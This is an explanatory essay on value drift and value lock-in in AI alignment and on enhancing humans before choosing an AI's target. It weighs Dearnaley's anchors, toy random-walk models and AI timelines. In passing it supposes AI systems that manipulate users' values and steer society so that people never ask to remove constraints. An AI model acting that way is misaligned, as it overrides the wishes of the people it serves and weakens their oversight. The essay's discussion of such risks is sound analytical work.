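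A series of approved changes can end in values that no one would have approved, because people can approve of their children's values without approving of everything their children go on to approve. The result is value drift, a cumulative change in values that no one intended as a whole. The opposite danger is value lock-in, in which someone fixes one set of values so that later people cannot revise it. The AI engineer Roger Dearnaley has argued that an AI aligned with human values might do nothing to stop drift, and that the obvious ways to stop it come close to lock-in.

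### Steering by a compass next to a magnet

Dearnaley imagines an AI whose goal is to make the world as good as possible by human values, whatever those turn out to be. As it studies people, it finds that their values come partly from genes and partly from upbringing, and that it can affect both. The AI is then guided by values that its own actions can change, and its goal doesn't specify which of the possible human values to bring about. An AI that makes one user easier to please exploits the same gap on a small scale.

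Agents usually have a reason to protect their goals. Someone who hates killing would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. But an AI whose goal is to satisfy human values would keep that goal even as the humans and their values changed. Dearnaley compares this to wanting to wear the latest fashions, a goal that someone can keep for life while replacing her wardrobe every year. If she could influence fashion, she would have a reason to favour clothes that are easy to get.

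An AI can change people's values only to a limited extent through culture. Religions have tried for millennia to make people more honest and less inclined to adultery, with mixed results, although a few sects suppressed sex so successfully that they almost died out. Changing people's values much further by existing methods usually takes terror, crippling guilt or lies. These do visible damage, so an AI could recognise the resulting values and disregard them. Cultural differences also partly cancel out when an AI pools the wishes of the whole world, although global communication is making cultures more alike.

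Genetic engineering and brain implants would remove most of these limits. At present, people tend to return to their inherited tastes after a fashion passes. Dearnaley imagines a society that decides for no good reason that everyone should love blue cheese. If people edited their genes to love it and passed the edit on to their children, the fashion would become part of human nature. He expects that within a century of the arrival of superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people), it would be possible to turn a person into something that cares mainly about making paperclips. This is speculation about technology that does not exist, and today's embryo selection is far less powerful.

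In the last step of the argument, people and their AI agree on one change after another. The AI serves whoever is alive at the time, so after each change it adopts the new values and helps with the next change. In 2026 Dearnaley's informed guess was that humanity had a roughly 50 per cent chance of ending up with unrecognisable values in this way. He thinks the first generation could come to understand the final society on its own terms and still reject it, which goes beyond the shock that people from 1800 would feel at modern marriages.

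### Removing psychopathy and weakening hatred of enemies

Dearnaley gives two examples of edits that might win wide support, one of which would remove psychopathy. He assumes for the sake of argument that psychopathy affects 2 to 4 per cent of people, that its causes are mainly genetic, and that editing a child's genes soon after birth could prevent it, though none of this is settled.

By Dearnaley's account, most psychopaths don't think anything is wrong with them and regard a conscience as a handicap. They wouldn't want everyone to be a psychopath, though, because they do best among trusting people. Most other people fear them and would rather nobody was born a psychopath. There is no good compromise between these wishes, so he expects that an AI would side with the majority and phase out psychopathy over a few generations. He thinks he agrees with this, though it makes him squeamish.

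In a town of 1,000 people with 30 psychopaths, the AI might at first find 970 people in favour of the edit and 30 against. A few generations later, it would find that all 1,000 approved, although nobody had changed their mind, because the edit would have removed its opponents from the alignment target. Most people might welcome this for psychopathy, because psychopaths do a lot of harm. But a majority could do the same to a harmless minority, such as people who are unusually devout or fond of solitude, and the AI would later find the same unanimous approval.

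Dearnaley's other example is people's capacity to see an enemy as less than human, which makes killing in war easier. If some countries edited out this capacity completely, they might lose wars to countries that kept it. He therefore suggests an edit that would let people dehumanise only a group that had already dehumanised others. If everyone had the edit, nobody would dehumanise others first, and the capacity would go unused unless people were badly misinformed. That exception is serious because war propaganda already presents the enemy as the side that started it, so a government that wanted a war would only have to make its propaganda convincing.

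The war edit would change a disposition nearly everyone has, so it would leave no unmodified group for comparison. If the old capacity had also supported something people valued, such as loyalty in a crisis, later generations might not notice what they had lost. Yet both edits would seem like improvements to most people today. An AI's target can therefore drift through reforms that people have good reasons to want, as well as through mistakes or manipulation.

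### A random walk with and without an anchor

A toy model with invented numbers shows how small steps add up and what an anchor would do. Suppose a society's values are a point in a space with many dimensions, and every step moves the point by 0.1 in a random direction. The typical distance from the starting point is:

distance = step size × √(number of steps)

After 400 steps, this is 0.1 × 20, or 2.0. Making people more cautious only delays the result. If every step were half as large, values would still reach a distance of 2.0, but it would take 1,600 steps.

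Now suppose that people always accept a move of 0.1 from their own values, and that the first generation would accept anything within 0.5 of its own. Values would typically leave that range after about 25 steps, even though people approved of every step when they took it.

An anchor pulls values back towards the starting point. If it removes 5 per cent of the accumulated distance at each step, the typical distance stops growing at:

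0.1 / √(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.32

Values would keep changing for ever, but they would usually stay within the range that the first generation could accept.

A random walk on a one- or two-dimensional grid is certain to return to its starting point eventually. In three dimensions the chance is only about a third, and it falls further in higher dimensions. Dearnaley's fear that lost values would never return therefore depends on people being able to change in many independent ways. The speed of change also depends on how long each step takes. A series of 400 steps takes 10,000 years if each step is a human generation of 25 years, but 400 years if each is a yearly update to a drug or an implant.

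The model's greatest weakness is its unsupported assumption that values change at random. People change their values because they learn things, face new conditions or follow a fashion, and changes of the first two kinds have a direction. If each step also included a push of 0.01 in the same direction, the push alone would move values by 4.0 after 400 steps, twice as far as the random part. The anchor would hold that movement to 0.2. That limit would be welcome if the push came from advertising, but if it came from people gradually discovering that animals suffer more than they had thought, the anchor would block moral progress.

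Change might also slow down by itself, perhaps because people would edit only a few dispositions that suit modern life badly and then stop. If each random step were 1 per cent smaller than the one before, values would settle about 0.7 from the start even without an anchor, which is slightly outside the range that the first generation would accept. Dearnaley admits that change might slow down but sees no reason to be certain that it would, since much cultural change is as arbitrary as changes in skirt length.

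### What could serve as an anchor?

The simplest fixed standard would be the values people held just before superintelligent AI arrived. An AI could study them in detail, because people today leave a huge record of writing and video. But people today have hardly thought about implants or edited minds, so their opinions on these are naive. Many also hold prejudices that later generations might be right to drop. The values of hunter-gatherers wouldn't provide a neutral standard either, even though human instincts evolved for the hunter-gatherer way of life. Their cultures varied widely, and none had to consider whether to edit a child's genes.

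Averaging people's values over a long period fails because the average moves too, although it sounds less arbitrary. Suppose the anchor still pulls values back by 5 per cent at each step, but now also moves 1 per cent of the way towards present values. By the formula for a treated woman and her slow assistant, a sixth of every change would be permanent. Values would still reach a distance of 2.0, but in roughly 14,400 steps instead of 400. An average can also be a bad standard. If people alternated between valuing freedom for a thousand years and valuing slavery for a thousand years, the average position would be in favour of a moderate amount of slavery.

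Dearnaley also considers a penalty on distance from an earlier standard. To measure the distance, an AI might count the ethical questions that people would now answer differently, giving more weight to important ones. It would then subtract a penalty from the value of any plan that took people further from the standard. The form of the penalty can determine whether it limits the total change. Suppose that each change moves values by 0.1 in the same direction and is worth 3 units to the people making it. If the penalty is 25 times the distance, each change adds 2.5 units to it, so the AI would approve every change. If the penalty is 25 times the square of the distance, the first change adds 0.25 units but the seventh adds 3.25, so the AI would stop at six. The designers would still have to choose the multiplier, which is 25 here, and Dearnaley has no method for doing that.

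He also imagines an AI that simulates many slightly different histories, discards those that end in disaster, and works out what the remaining societies would think of each other. Each would probably rank itself first, so the winner would be the one that most of the others found tolerable. No single generation would be the judge, but the method would take enormous computing power. If the simulated societies used it too, they would grow alike and their opinions would no longer be independent.

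### Inherited dispositions as the fixed point

Dearnaley's own tentative proposal bases the AI's goals on human instincts instead of opinions. The AI would follow the values people currently hold and use evolved instincts to break ties. It would count a genetic change to those values only if the altered people could survive with stone-age technology at least as well as their ancestors could. It would not count values that came from an implant.

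This has some odd results. The psychopathy edit would fail because psychopathy could evolve again in a trusting population, so the AI would have to keep considering what psychopaths would have wanted even after the last of them had died. The war edit would pass if Dearnaley is right that groups with it would do better than groups without it. But survival is a poor test of good values. In the Stone Age, a readiness to wipe out neighbouring tribes might have helped a group survive, and concern for strangers on another continent would have contributed almost nothing.

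In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Dearnaley later develops the idea into a definition of human values as the preferences about outcomes that people have evolved to share. These preferences settle some questions, such as whether an AI may kill everyone, but leave many others open. Dearnaley recognises that some instincts no longer suit people's circumstances, such as the love of sugar and fat that helped hunter-gatherers but now contributes to diabetes. In such cases, he falls back on something like coherent extrapolated volition, perhaps with a limit on how far the AI may extrapolate. He therefore supplements evolved preferences with a process that could itself lead people away from them.

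A commenter on the article objects that evolved instincts favour one's own tribe, and that concern for all humanity is a late and unusual development. The article argues for wider concern on the grounds that people's sense of fairness covers everyone in their society, and that global trade has made nearly everyone part of one society. But people can buy a phone made on the other side of the world without feeling that they owe its makers what they owe their neighbours. Extending fairness that far seems to depend on argument and culture, and the anchor was supposed to work without them.

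If later generations can remove an anchor, those whose values have already moved a little may weaken it, which would let their children's values move further. If they can't remove it, the AI has to oppose them, perhaps by steering society long beforehand so that they never ask to remove it. Dearnaley calls this a posthumous veto. He sees no rational way to choose between keeping such a veto and giving it up, and suspects that people's answers mostly reflect whether they like or fear new things.

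### Would a well-aligned AI prevent drift anyway?

Some of Dearnaley's critics think he has misunderstood how values should change. One critic distinguishes between what people want for its own sake and what they want as a means to something else. A man who wants all human beings to flourish, but believes one race is less than human, may drop that belief after meeting some of its members. His behaviour would then change while his basic aim stayed the same. On this view, learning should change only people's means, so an AI could lock in their basic aims at once without preventing moral progress.

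Dearnaley replies that people cannot sort their values so neatly. Eating is an end in itself for the body, yet many people pay hundreds of dollars a month for semaglutide to feel less hungry. Many Christians also want to become better Christians for its own sake, which is a wish to have different aims. The critic answers that people who take semaglutide are only giving up some pleasure now for greater benefits later. This explains semaglutide but not the wish to become a different kind of person. The ambitious woman may not know whether she values striving for its own sake or for the respect it brings. If an AI locked in the wrong answer, she could never correct it.

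The same critic asks why an AI that could foresee the outcome would let the changes continue, when it could instead cure diseases, stop people from building a dangerous successor, and then switch itself off. Dearnaley answers that the AI would be aligned with the people alive at the time, and they would want the next step. It might know that their ancestors would have hated the result and still have no reason to care.

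Whether the critic is right therefore depends on the AI's target. In the society that edited out jealousy, an AI that served present wishes might foresee the loss of attachment and still help bring it about. An AI that extrapolated from the first generation's wishes would warn the parents before the first edit. Designers would have to choose between these targets before they built the AI, which supports Dearnaley's view that the problem cannot wait. But even the second AI could give only a rough warning, because small accidents can change the course of a culture and the AI would also have to predict what it and other AIs would invent. It might predict that close attachments were at risk, but not which generation would give them up.

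The objection that anchoring privileges one generation is harder to answer. The people who happen to build the first superintelligent AI have no special claim to decide what everyone after them may value. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* also defends a duty not to prevent legitimate value changes, which a permanent anchor could breach. Dearnaley agrees that anchoring is presumptuous, but points out that giving such an AI any permanent goal is presumptuous too. He considers averaging the values of everyone who has ever lived, of whom only about one in fourteen is alive now. This would reduce the present generation's power, but it would give more weight to people who approved of slavery.

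### Comparing drift with lock-in

Researchers have recently begun studying how AI could cause lock-in without anyone intending it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a loop in which language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users, and then learn from what those users write. It predicts that people's views will become less diverse and that populations may converge on false beliefs. The paper claims the first real-world evidence of a loop that reinforces users' beliefs, but leaves open how the loop interacts with forces that encourage people to explore new ideas. Those forces could decide whether the effect is permanent. Even a stubborn belief, though, is easier to revise than an inherited disposition.

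The mathematical model of Tomašev and colleagues suggests that lock-in could slow down institutions as well as individuals. In one version, laws and customs respond partly to outside conditions, such as new technology, and partly to what people currently value. The whole society then changes at the rate:

rate = outside rate / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ))

Here κ is the speed at which institutions follow public values. As before, w represents people's learning, α their assistants' influence and λ the assistants' updating. If κ and w are equal, a society without assistants changes at half the outside rate. With assistants, it changes at a third of the outside rate if α equals λ, and at a sixth if α is four times λ. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation, because people hold back their institutions, which then give people less to adapt to.

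They propose almost the opposite of Dearnaley's remedy. An assistant would weaken its influence whenever its user's values had fallen far behind conditions, and it would update its model of her faster. Dearnaley's anchor would pull values back harder the further they moved.

Each remedy suits a different kind of change. When a drought forces a farming community to share water and it comes to value thrift, an assistant should accept the change. When people edit their children to suit a fashion, an anchor would do little harm and might preserve something important. But to tell these cases apart, an AI would need a standard for distinguishing a good reason from a passing enthusiasm, and people whose values had drifted would judge by a different standard from their ancestors. Dearnaley would like values to change only for reasons that earlier people would also accept after reflection, but he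 hasn't found a mechanism to ensure this.

The strongest argument against lock-in is that it makes mistakes permanent. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in February 2026, the philosopher Will MacAskill argued that nobody knows enough about the best possible future to aim directly for it. Locking in today's best guesses could therefore preserve errors that people can't yet see. Drift at least lets later generations correct their ancestors' mistakes, though they may also discard what their ancestors got right.

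Drift does not reliably prevent lock-in, however, because any generation might decide to fix its own values. If each had a 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would do it within 100 steps would be 63 per cent. By the 100th step, values in the toy model would typically be 1.0 from where they began, twice as far as the first generation would accept. Humanity could end up with permanent values that were neither its original ones nor the result of careful thought.

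Keeping societies different would reduce both risks. If 100 societies drifted independently for 400 steps, each would typically be 2.0 from the start, but their average would be only 0.2 away because they would have moved in different directions. If they copied each other at every step, the average would move as far as any one of them. Tomašev and colleagues describe a population of two groups that need opposite values, +1 and −1. When the groups influence each other strongly enough, both end up near zero, which suits neither. They also warn that a single set of values written by an AI's developer could erase such differences even between groups with little contact.

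Dearnaley would worry less if humanity were spreading to other stars, because separate societies could change in different ways and some might keep what others lost. He expects people to change themselves much faster than they could settle other planets. But communities on Earth can also differ if nobody forces an edit on all of them. If some families never edited out jealousy or grief, the grandchildren of those who did could still meet people who missed their dead, and an AI that learned from everyone would still find close attachment among human values.

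## Should people be enhanced before they decide what an AI should aim at?

Anyone who wants to avoid both drift and lock-in has to make hard choices before building a powerful AI. Some people doubt that anyone alive is intelligent enough to make them, so they propose enhancing people first. This would probably help only if governments also halted AI development for decades, because children selected as embryos take 20 years to grow up and nobody has a proven way to make adults much more intelligent. Modestly enhanced people would probably keep human motives, which makes them a safer starting point than a machine, but that doesn't make it safe to give them power over everyone else.

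### Smarter people first, then the AI

In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note to Arbital's article on coherent extrapolated volition, saying that the proposal "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans" (people without enhancement) "to try implementing", even if they had a long time to deliberate. He had just accepted that a small group who wanted to harm others could use the bargaining rules of a simulated parliament to take control of it. He wrote that anyone who could not reliably spot such a flaw, potentially including himself, was not smart enough to carry out the proposal.

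Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They make the case for enhancement in an online supplement, *Why would making humans smarter help?* They argue that today's researchers cannot solve alignment and might not know whether they had. Alchemists, for example, felt sure they were close to making gold, and scientists still cling to their theories until experiments force them to stop. An AI clever enough to solve alignment for the researchers would be dangerous, and they could not check its answer. People one or two steps beyond Einstein might notice their own rationalisations and expect an idea to work only when it would. They would also have human brains and emotions, so nobody would have to build human motives into them.

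The argument is mainly about how to align an AI, not which target to choose. A brilliant engineer could work out how to make an AI reliably follow any target, then let the public choose the target.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen of the Berkeley Genomics Project, who writes online as tsvibt, has a more ambitious goal. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), he calls for many people whose cognitive abilities are seven standard deviations above average, a level about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. He thinks genetic engineering of embryos is the method that will work, and that it could add about 50 IQ points, or 3.3 standard deviations. That would take an average child less than halfway to that level. If the enhanced children's scores varied as much as people's scores do now, about one in 9,000 would reach it, or roughly 110 in a million. The plan would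 therefore require very large numbers of enhanced children, and nobody could tell in advance which of them would want to work on AI.

### Would they still have human motives?

If the gains are small, people probably should be enhanced first. The studies of siblings and twins found only modest differences in political attitudes between more and less intelligent people. Benson-Tilsen's *Downside risks of genomic selection* (2022) also mentions the Flynn effect, the rise in intelligence test scores during the twentieth century, which people generally consider good. People who scored higher than their grandparents did not lose their human motives. But changes in schooling and health may explain much of that rise, so it is only a rough guide to what changing genes would do.

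Human motives also include cruelty and a love of power. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a power grab is a reasonable worry, but think it is manageable if the people chosen are visibly altruistic from the start, become more intelligent only slowly, and work in a well-designed institution. An adult could meet these conditions. Colleagues who had known a researcher for twenty years could watch for signs that she was becoming colder, and her doctors could stop the enhancement. An embryo has not yet shown any altruism, and its whole genetic advantage is present from conception. These safeguards therefore work worst for enhancing embryos, the method Benson-Tilsen thinks most likely to work.

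Extreme enhancement is much harder to judge, because no one has met a person seven standard deviations above average. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Benson-Tilsen's overview objects that nobody knows how to increase intelligence, in people or in AI, while keeping preferences the same. Benson-Tilsen thinks the danger is greatest for brain emulation, in which scientists would scan a brain, simulate it on a computer and then improve the software. The deeper parts of the brain strongly influence what people value, but they are more varied than the cortex and harder to model accurately. Engineers might fill gaps in the model with whatever made the simulation work, and end up with a mind that reasoned like a person but wanted different things.

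Evolution provides another reason for caution. If a simple genetic change made people more intelligent without any disadvantages, it should already have spread. This idea, known as Algernon's law, suggests that many of the remaining ways to raise intelligence have disadvantages. Some of these no longer matter, such as a brain that burns more energy, which would have been a burden during a famine but is hardly a problem when food is plentiful. But other changes might weaken people's attachment to each other, which would matter a great deal in someone designing an AI.

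Better reasoning could also change people's motives, even if the enhancement didn't alter them directly. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that enhanced people would notice their own rationalisations, but some kindness may depend on them. Suppose a researcher cares about poor people partly because she believes she could easily have been one of them. If she came to think this belief made no sense, her concern might survive on other grounds or gradually fade. Her colleagues would struggle to tell whether she had corrected a mistake or lost something valuable, especially if they could no longer follow her arguments.

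Even so, she would probably differ much less from her colleagues than any human being would from an AI with unknown aims. This is a good reason to prefer enhanced people to such an AI, but not a reason to have them, rather than ordinary people, choose the target.

### A child selected in 2027

A child selected as an embryo in 2027 will turn 20 in about 2047. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher, and the child would be a baby then. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus showed October 2032 as the expected date of the first general AI system, and the child would be about five by that date.

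*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported much later dates for general AI, with a median of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction. These dates assume that general AI arrives before 2100, and the institute counts an AI as general only if it outperforms most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If these forecasts are right, the child might still be at university when general AI arrives.

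She would also be only slightly more intelligent than her parents' other embryos would have been, since choosing the best of ten adds about 5 IQ points at most with academic scores. Stronger methods would take longer. One commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen's list of objections to his own plan, estimates that $200 million to $1 billion could make them technically possible within five to ten years. The first children would then turn 20 in the 2050s. Another commenter expects a lightly modified generation to grow up before anyone risks larger changes, and makes a rough guess of 50 years.

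If h is the chance that general AI arrives in any given year, the chance that it still hasn't arrived after t years is:

(1 − h)ᵗ

| Enhanced people are ready after | h = 2% | h = 5% | h = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 67% | 36% | 12% |
| 30 years | 55% | 21% | 4% |
| 50 years | 36% | 8% | 0.5% |

Benson-Tilsen concedes in a 2026 *FAQ* that genetic enhancement is "almost totally useless" if general AI arrives within 15 years, but he argues that it is still worth speeding up. If enhanced people could make the world safe in 40 years instead of 50, they would prevent any disaster that AI would have caused in that last decade. If general AI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year, the chance that it first arrives in that decade is about 5 per cent. If the yearly chance is 10 per cent, the figure is about 1 per cent. These are large benefits when everyone's life is at stake, but they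 assume that enhanced people would succeed. If they had only a one in ten chance of success, the benefits would fall to about 0.5 and 0.1 per cent.

He also doubts that general AI is as close as many people think. He thinks today's systems got most of their abilities by copying what people had already worked out, and that they still lag behind people in learning from few examples and forming new concepts. That gap has been closing quickly, so it is a weak basis for a plan that needs decades.

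Halting AI development would improve the odds much more than speeding up the biology. Suppose the yearly chance is 5 per cent and governments impose a halt after three years. If the halt lasts until the children grow up, the chance of reaching that point is 86 per cent, compared with 36 per cent without a halt. A five-year halt would raise the chance from 36 to only 46 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want to shut down the leading AI companies first. They say enhancement is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032, and that enhanced researchers might need years or decades to do the work.

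The computer engineer Wei Dai also thinks a long pause may be necessary, for reasons beyond losing control of an AI. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he doubts that people can solve all the other problems without a pause that might last decades. These include extreme concentrations of power, AI that can manipulate people, and how to treat AI systems that might be conscious, which may require a much better understanding of consciousness. A pause that long would give enhanced children time to grow up, but it would also have to last through several changes of government in every country able to build advanced AI.

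### Could adults be enhanced sooner?

One comment on *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* recommends enhancing adults because that would avoid the wait for children to grow up. But no method has yet come close to producing the kind of person the plan needs.

Existing drugs such as modafinil have modest effects, and Benson-Tilsen considers such drugs far too weak. He is somewhat more interested in natural signalling molecules that might make an adult brain learn more like a child's. But he has not studied the idea enough to know whether it makes sense, and adults may have permanently lost some of the connections that children have.

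Brain implants let some paralysed people control a computer, but that does not make them better at philosophy or mathematics. Benson-Tilsen is more hopeful about using electrodes to connect distant parts of one brain. He estimates that this would take more than a million connections, while current implants provide fewer than 10,000 and tend to kill neurons where surgeons insert them. Connecting two people's brains might require only about a hundredth as many, but it isn't clear that two connected people would think much better than two people talking.

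Gene editing in adults is, in theory, the most ambitious option. Editors would have to reach a large share of the brain's cells without damaging their DNA, and many genes that affect intelligence have most of their effect before adulthood. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic estimate of the maximum gain is two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. The estimate doesn't come from a trial, and he says he made up the figures in his table comparing the methods.

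Testing any of these methods would be slow. A scientist who tries a new brain treatment on a volunteer may wait a year for one result, whereas geneticists can learn from the genomes and test scores of people who are already alive. Animal tests can show whether the treatment is safe, but not whether it would help a person think about AI. If researchers needed ten rounds of testing and each took two years, the work would take 20 years, long enough for a child born today to grow up. Benson-Tilsen says he would probably join an effort to enhance adults if it had the scale of the Manhattan Project.

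AI tools can already help people solve harder problems. One commenter on his overview says ChatGPT lets him write more complicated programs. But enhancement is meant to produce people who can judge an AI without having to trust one, and relying on an AI to improve their judgement would partly defeat that purpose.

### More brainpower for AI research too

Enhanced people could work on building more powerful AI instead of making it safe. Suppose that, at the present pace, alignment would take another 60 years and general AI another 30. If enhanced people doubled the speed of both, alignment would take 30 years and general AI 15. Unaligned AI would still come first, and 15 years sooner. Alignment would finish first only if enhancement sped up alignment research more than twice as much as AI research.

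Enhancing human intelligence might speed up AI research more than alignment research. Benson-Tilsen raises this possibility in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, where he lists objections to test his own view, though he doesn't endorse them all. AI researchers can run many experiments at once and quickly see what works. Alignment researchers cannot yet study the systems that worry them most, and each newcomer has to learn why earlier ideas failed before making progress. Alignment may therefore benefit mainly from a few extraordinary people, while AI research can also use many people who are merely very clever, and high pay would attract many of them.

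A ban on AI development would help, but it would work least well against theoretical research, which enhanced people would speed up most because it depends heavily on brilliant ideas. Inspectors can find the huge data centres that companies use to train advanced models, but they would struggle to find a small group developing new theories of intelligence on ordinary computers.

Benson-Tilsen's main reply in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) is the reversal test. He argues that making everyone less intelligent would not reduce the danger from AI and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one, so making people more intelligent probably would reduce the danger. The first claim is doubtful, because less intelligent people might take much longer to build general AI. One of the objections he lists also counters the test. Laws and institutions have adapted to people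 as they are now, and a sudden change in intelligence could leave them unable to control dangerous research, even if the old level was not special.

He also argues that cleverer researchers would recognise the danger sooner, much as someone who understands exponential growth takes a pandemic seriously after the first thousand cases. If nearly all of the world's ablest people refused to build general AI, others would find it harder to dismiss the warnings. A commenter replies that millions of people already have IQs above 145, and almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. This weakens Benson-Tilsen's argument, because it suggests that intelligence alone does little to make people notice or act on such problems. People far above that level might behave differently, but there is no evidence yet that they would.

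His most modest reply is that enhanced people could cure diseases and make society richer, which would weaken the case for rushing to build AI. This argument might persuade the public, but he accepts that many developers mainly want money or power and would find another justification for rushing.

### Who would be enhanced?

The first people to be enhanced might form a small, close group. They could share the same mistakes, criticise each other too little, and persuade everyone else to trust them. A comment on *The principle of genomic liberty* raises a similar worry about countries. If citizens of rich countries had much more capable children than citizens of poor ones, resentment could make governments less effective just when they needed to manage the risks of AI well.

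Benson-Tilsen's answer is to make enhancement available to everyone. *The principle of genomic liberty*, a Berkeley Genomics Project proposal, would give parents broad freedom to choose their children's genomes. Wide access would spread the benefits and make it harder for one group to control the rest. But it would give up the safeguard of choosing altruistic people to enhance, since selfish and reckless parents could use the technology too. Benson-Tilsen suspects early users might be unusually willing to break norms and might try to recruit their children to their causes.

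Restricting enhancement to carefully chosen researchers would have the opposite problem, because someone would have to choose them, and a government might prefer loyal researchers to kind ones. If these researchers controlled the first powerful AI, they would not need superhuman minds to misuse it, since even an ordinary person can seize power with enough money and allies. The danger therefore remains even if a commenter on *Why not to solve alignment by making superintelligent humans?* is right that the intelligence needed to take over the world is probably far above the level needed to help with research, and may be beyond any human brain.

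People may also become more capable without becoming wiser. Benson-Tilsen compares this to a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. IQ is much easier to measure than wisdom, so parents will probably be able to select for IQ first. He hopes that if enough children are exceptionally intelligent, some will also be wise by chance. That would help only if others could recognise the wise ones and put them in charge.

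Selecting directly for kindness would let parents or governments decide what kindness means. A comment on *Genomic emancipation* calls selection for particular personality traits immoral and warns that it could have very dark consequences. Not selecting for personality would avoid this deliberate control, but enhancement could still change children's motives by accident. Researchers could test enhanced children for such changes, but a child who knew what they hoped to find could learn to give the answers they wanted.

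### Leaving the choice until later

People could also postpone choosing a permanent target, whether or not they enhance anyone. Arbital's article on coherent extrapolated volition recommends giving the first powerful AI a limited task, such as removing the immediate danger from other AI projects. Only a second AI would act on humanity's extrapolated wishes. The first AI would still have to be safe, but its makers would not have to define everything people value. Ordinary people could then see whether any enhanced people were wiser before relying on their judgement about the second AI's target.

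People can agree more easily on how to choose an AI's target than on the target itself. Two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can still agree on which experiments should settle it. Similarly, people with different values could agree today on a procedure for choosing the target, and set up checks to make sure that whoever builds the later AI follows it. They would be more likely to accept a fair procedure before they knew who would win. The procedure would also have to specify whether it counted people's wishes before or after enhancement, because anyone already planning a large enhancement programme would know which rule favoured them.

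Reviewing the result before acting on it would catch some mistakes but would tempt the reviewers to impose their own values. Arbital describes a hypothetical case in which ancient Greeks design an AI to extrapolate their wishes, look at the future it recommends, and cancel it because it contains too few glorious deaths in battle. If they didn't look, they might miss an error that would destroy their world. One proposed compromise is to let a single person see the result and answer only yes or no, so that nobody could rewrite it. An enhanced reviewer might understand the result better, but she would judge it by the values she had after enhancement.

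If the decision remains open to revision, people need tolerable rules in the meantime. For example, the limited AI could prevent attacks and enforce the ban on other powerful AI, but have no authority to change people's values or select their children. An independent body could review the AI's powers every ten years and extend them only if both enhanced and unenhanced people consented. If the two groups disagreed, the powers would lapse, so both groups would need a safe way to live without the AI exercising those powers.

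Postponing the decision has its own dangers. Whoever controlled the limited AI might use it to stay in power, and people might become too dependent on it to switch it off. Their values would also keep changing while they waited. There is no obvious point at which they would be wise enough to choose. Enhanced people might say they were ready long before everyone else agreed, or they might want to wait for an even more intelligent generation.
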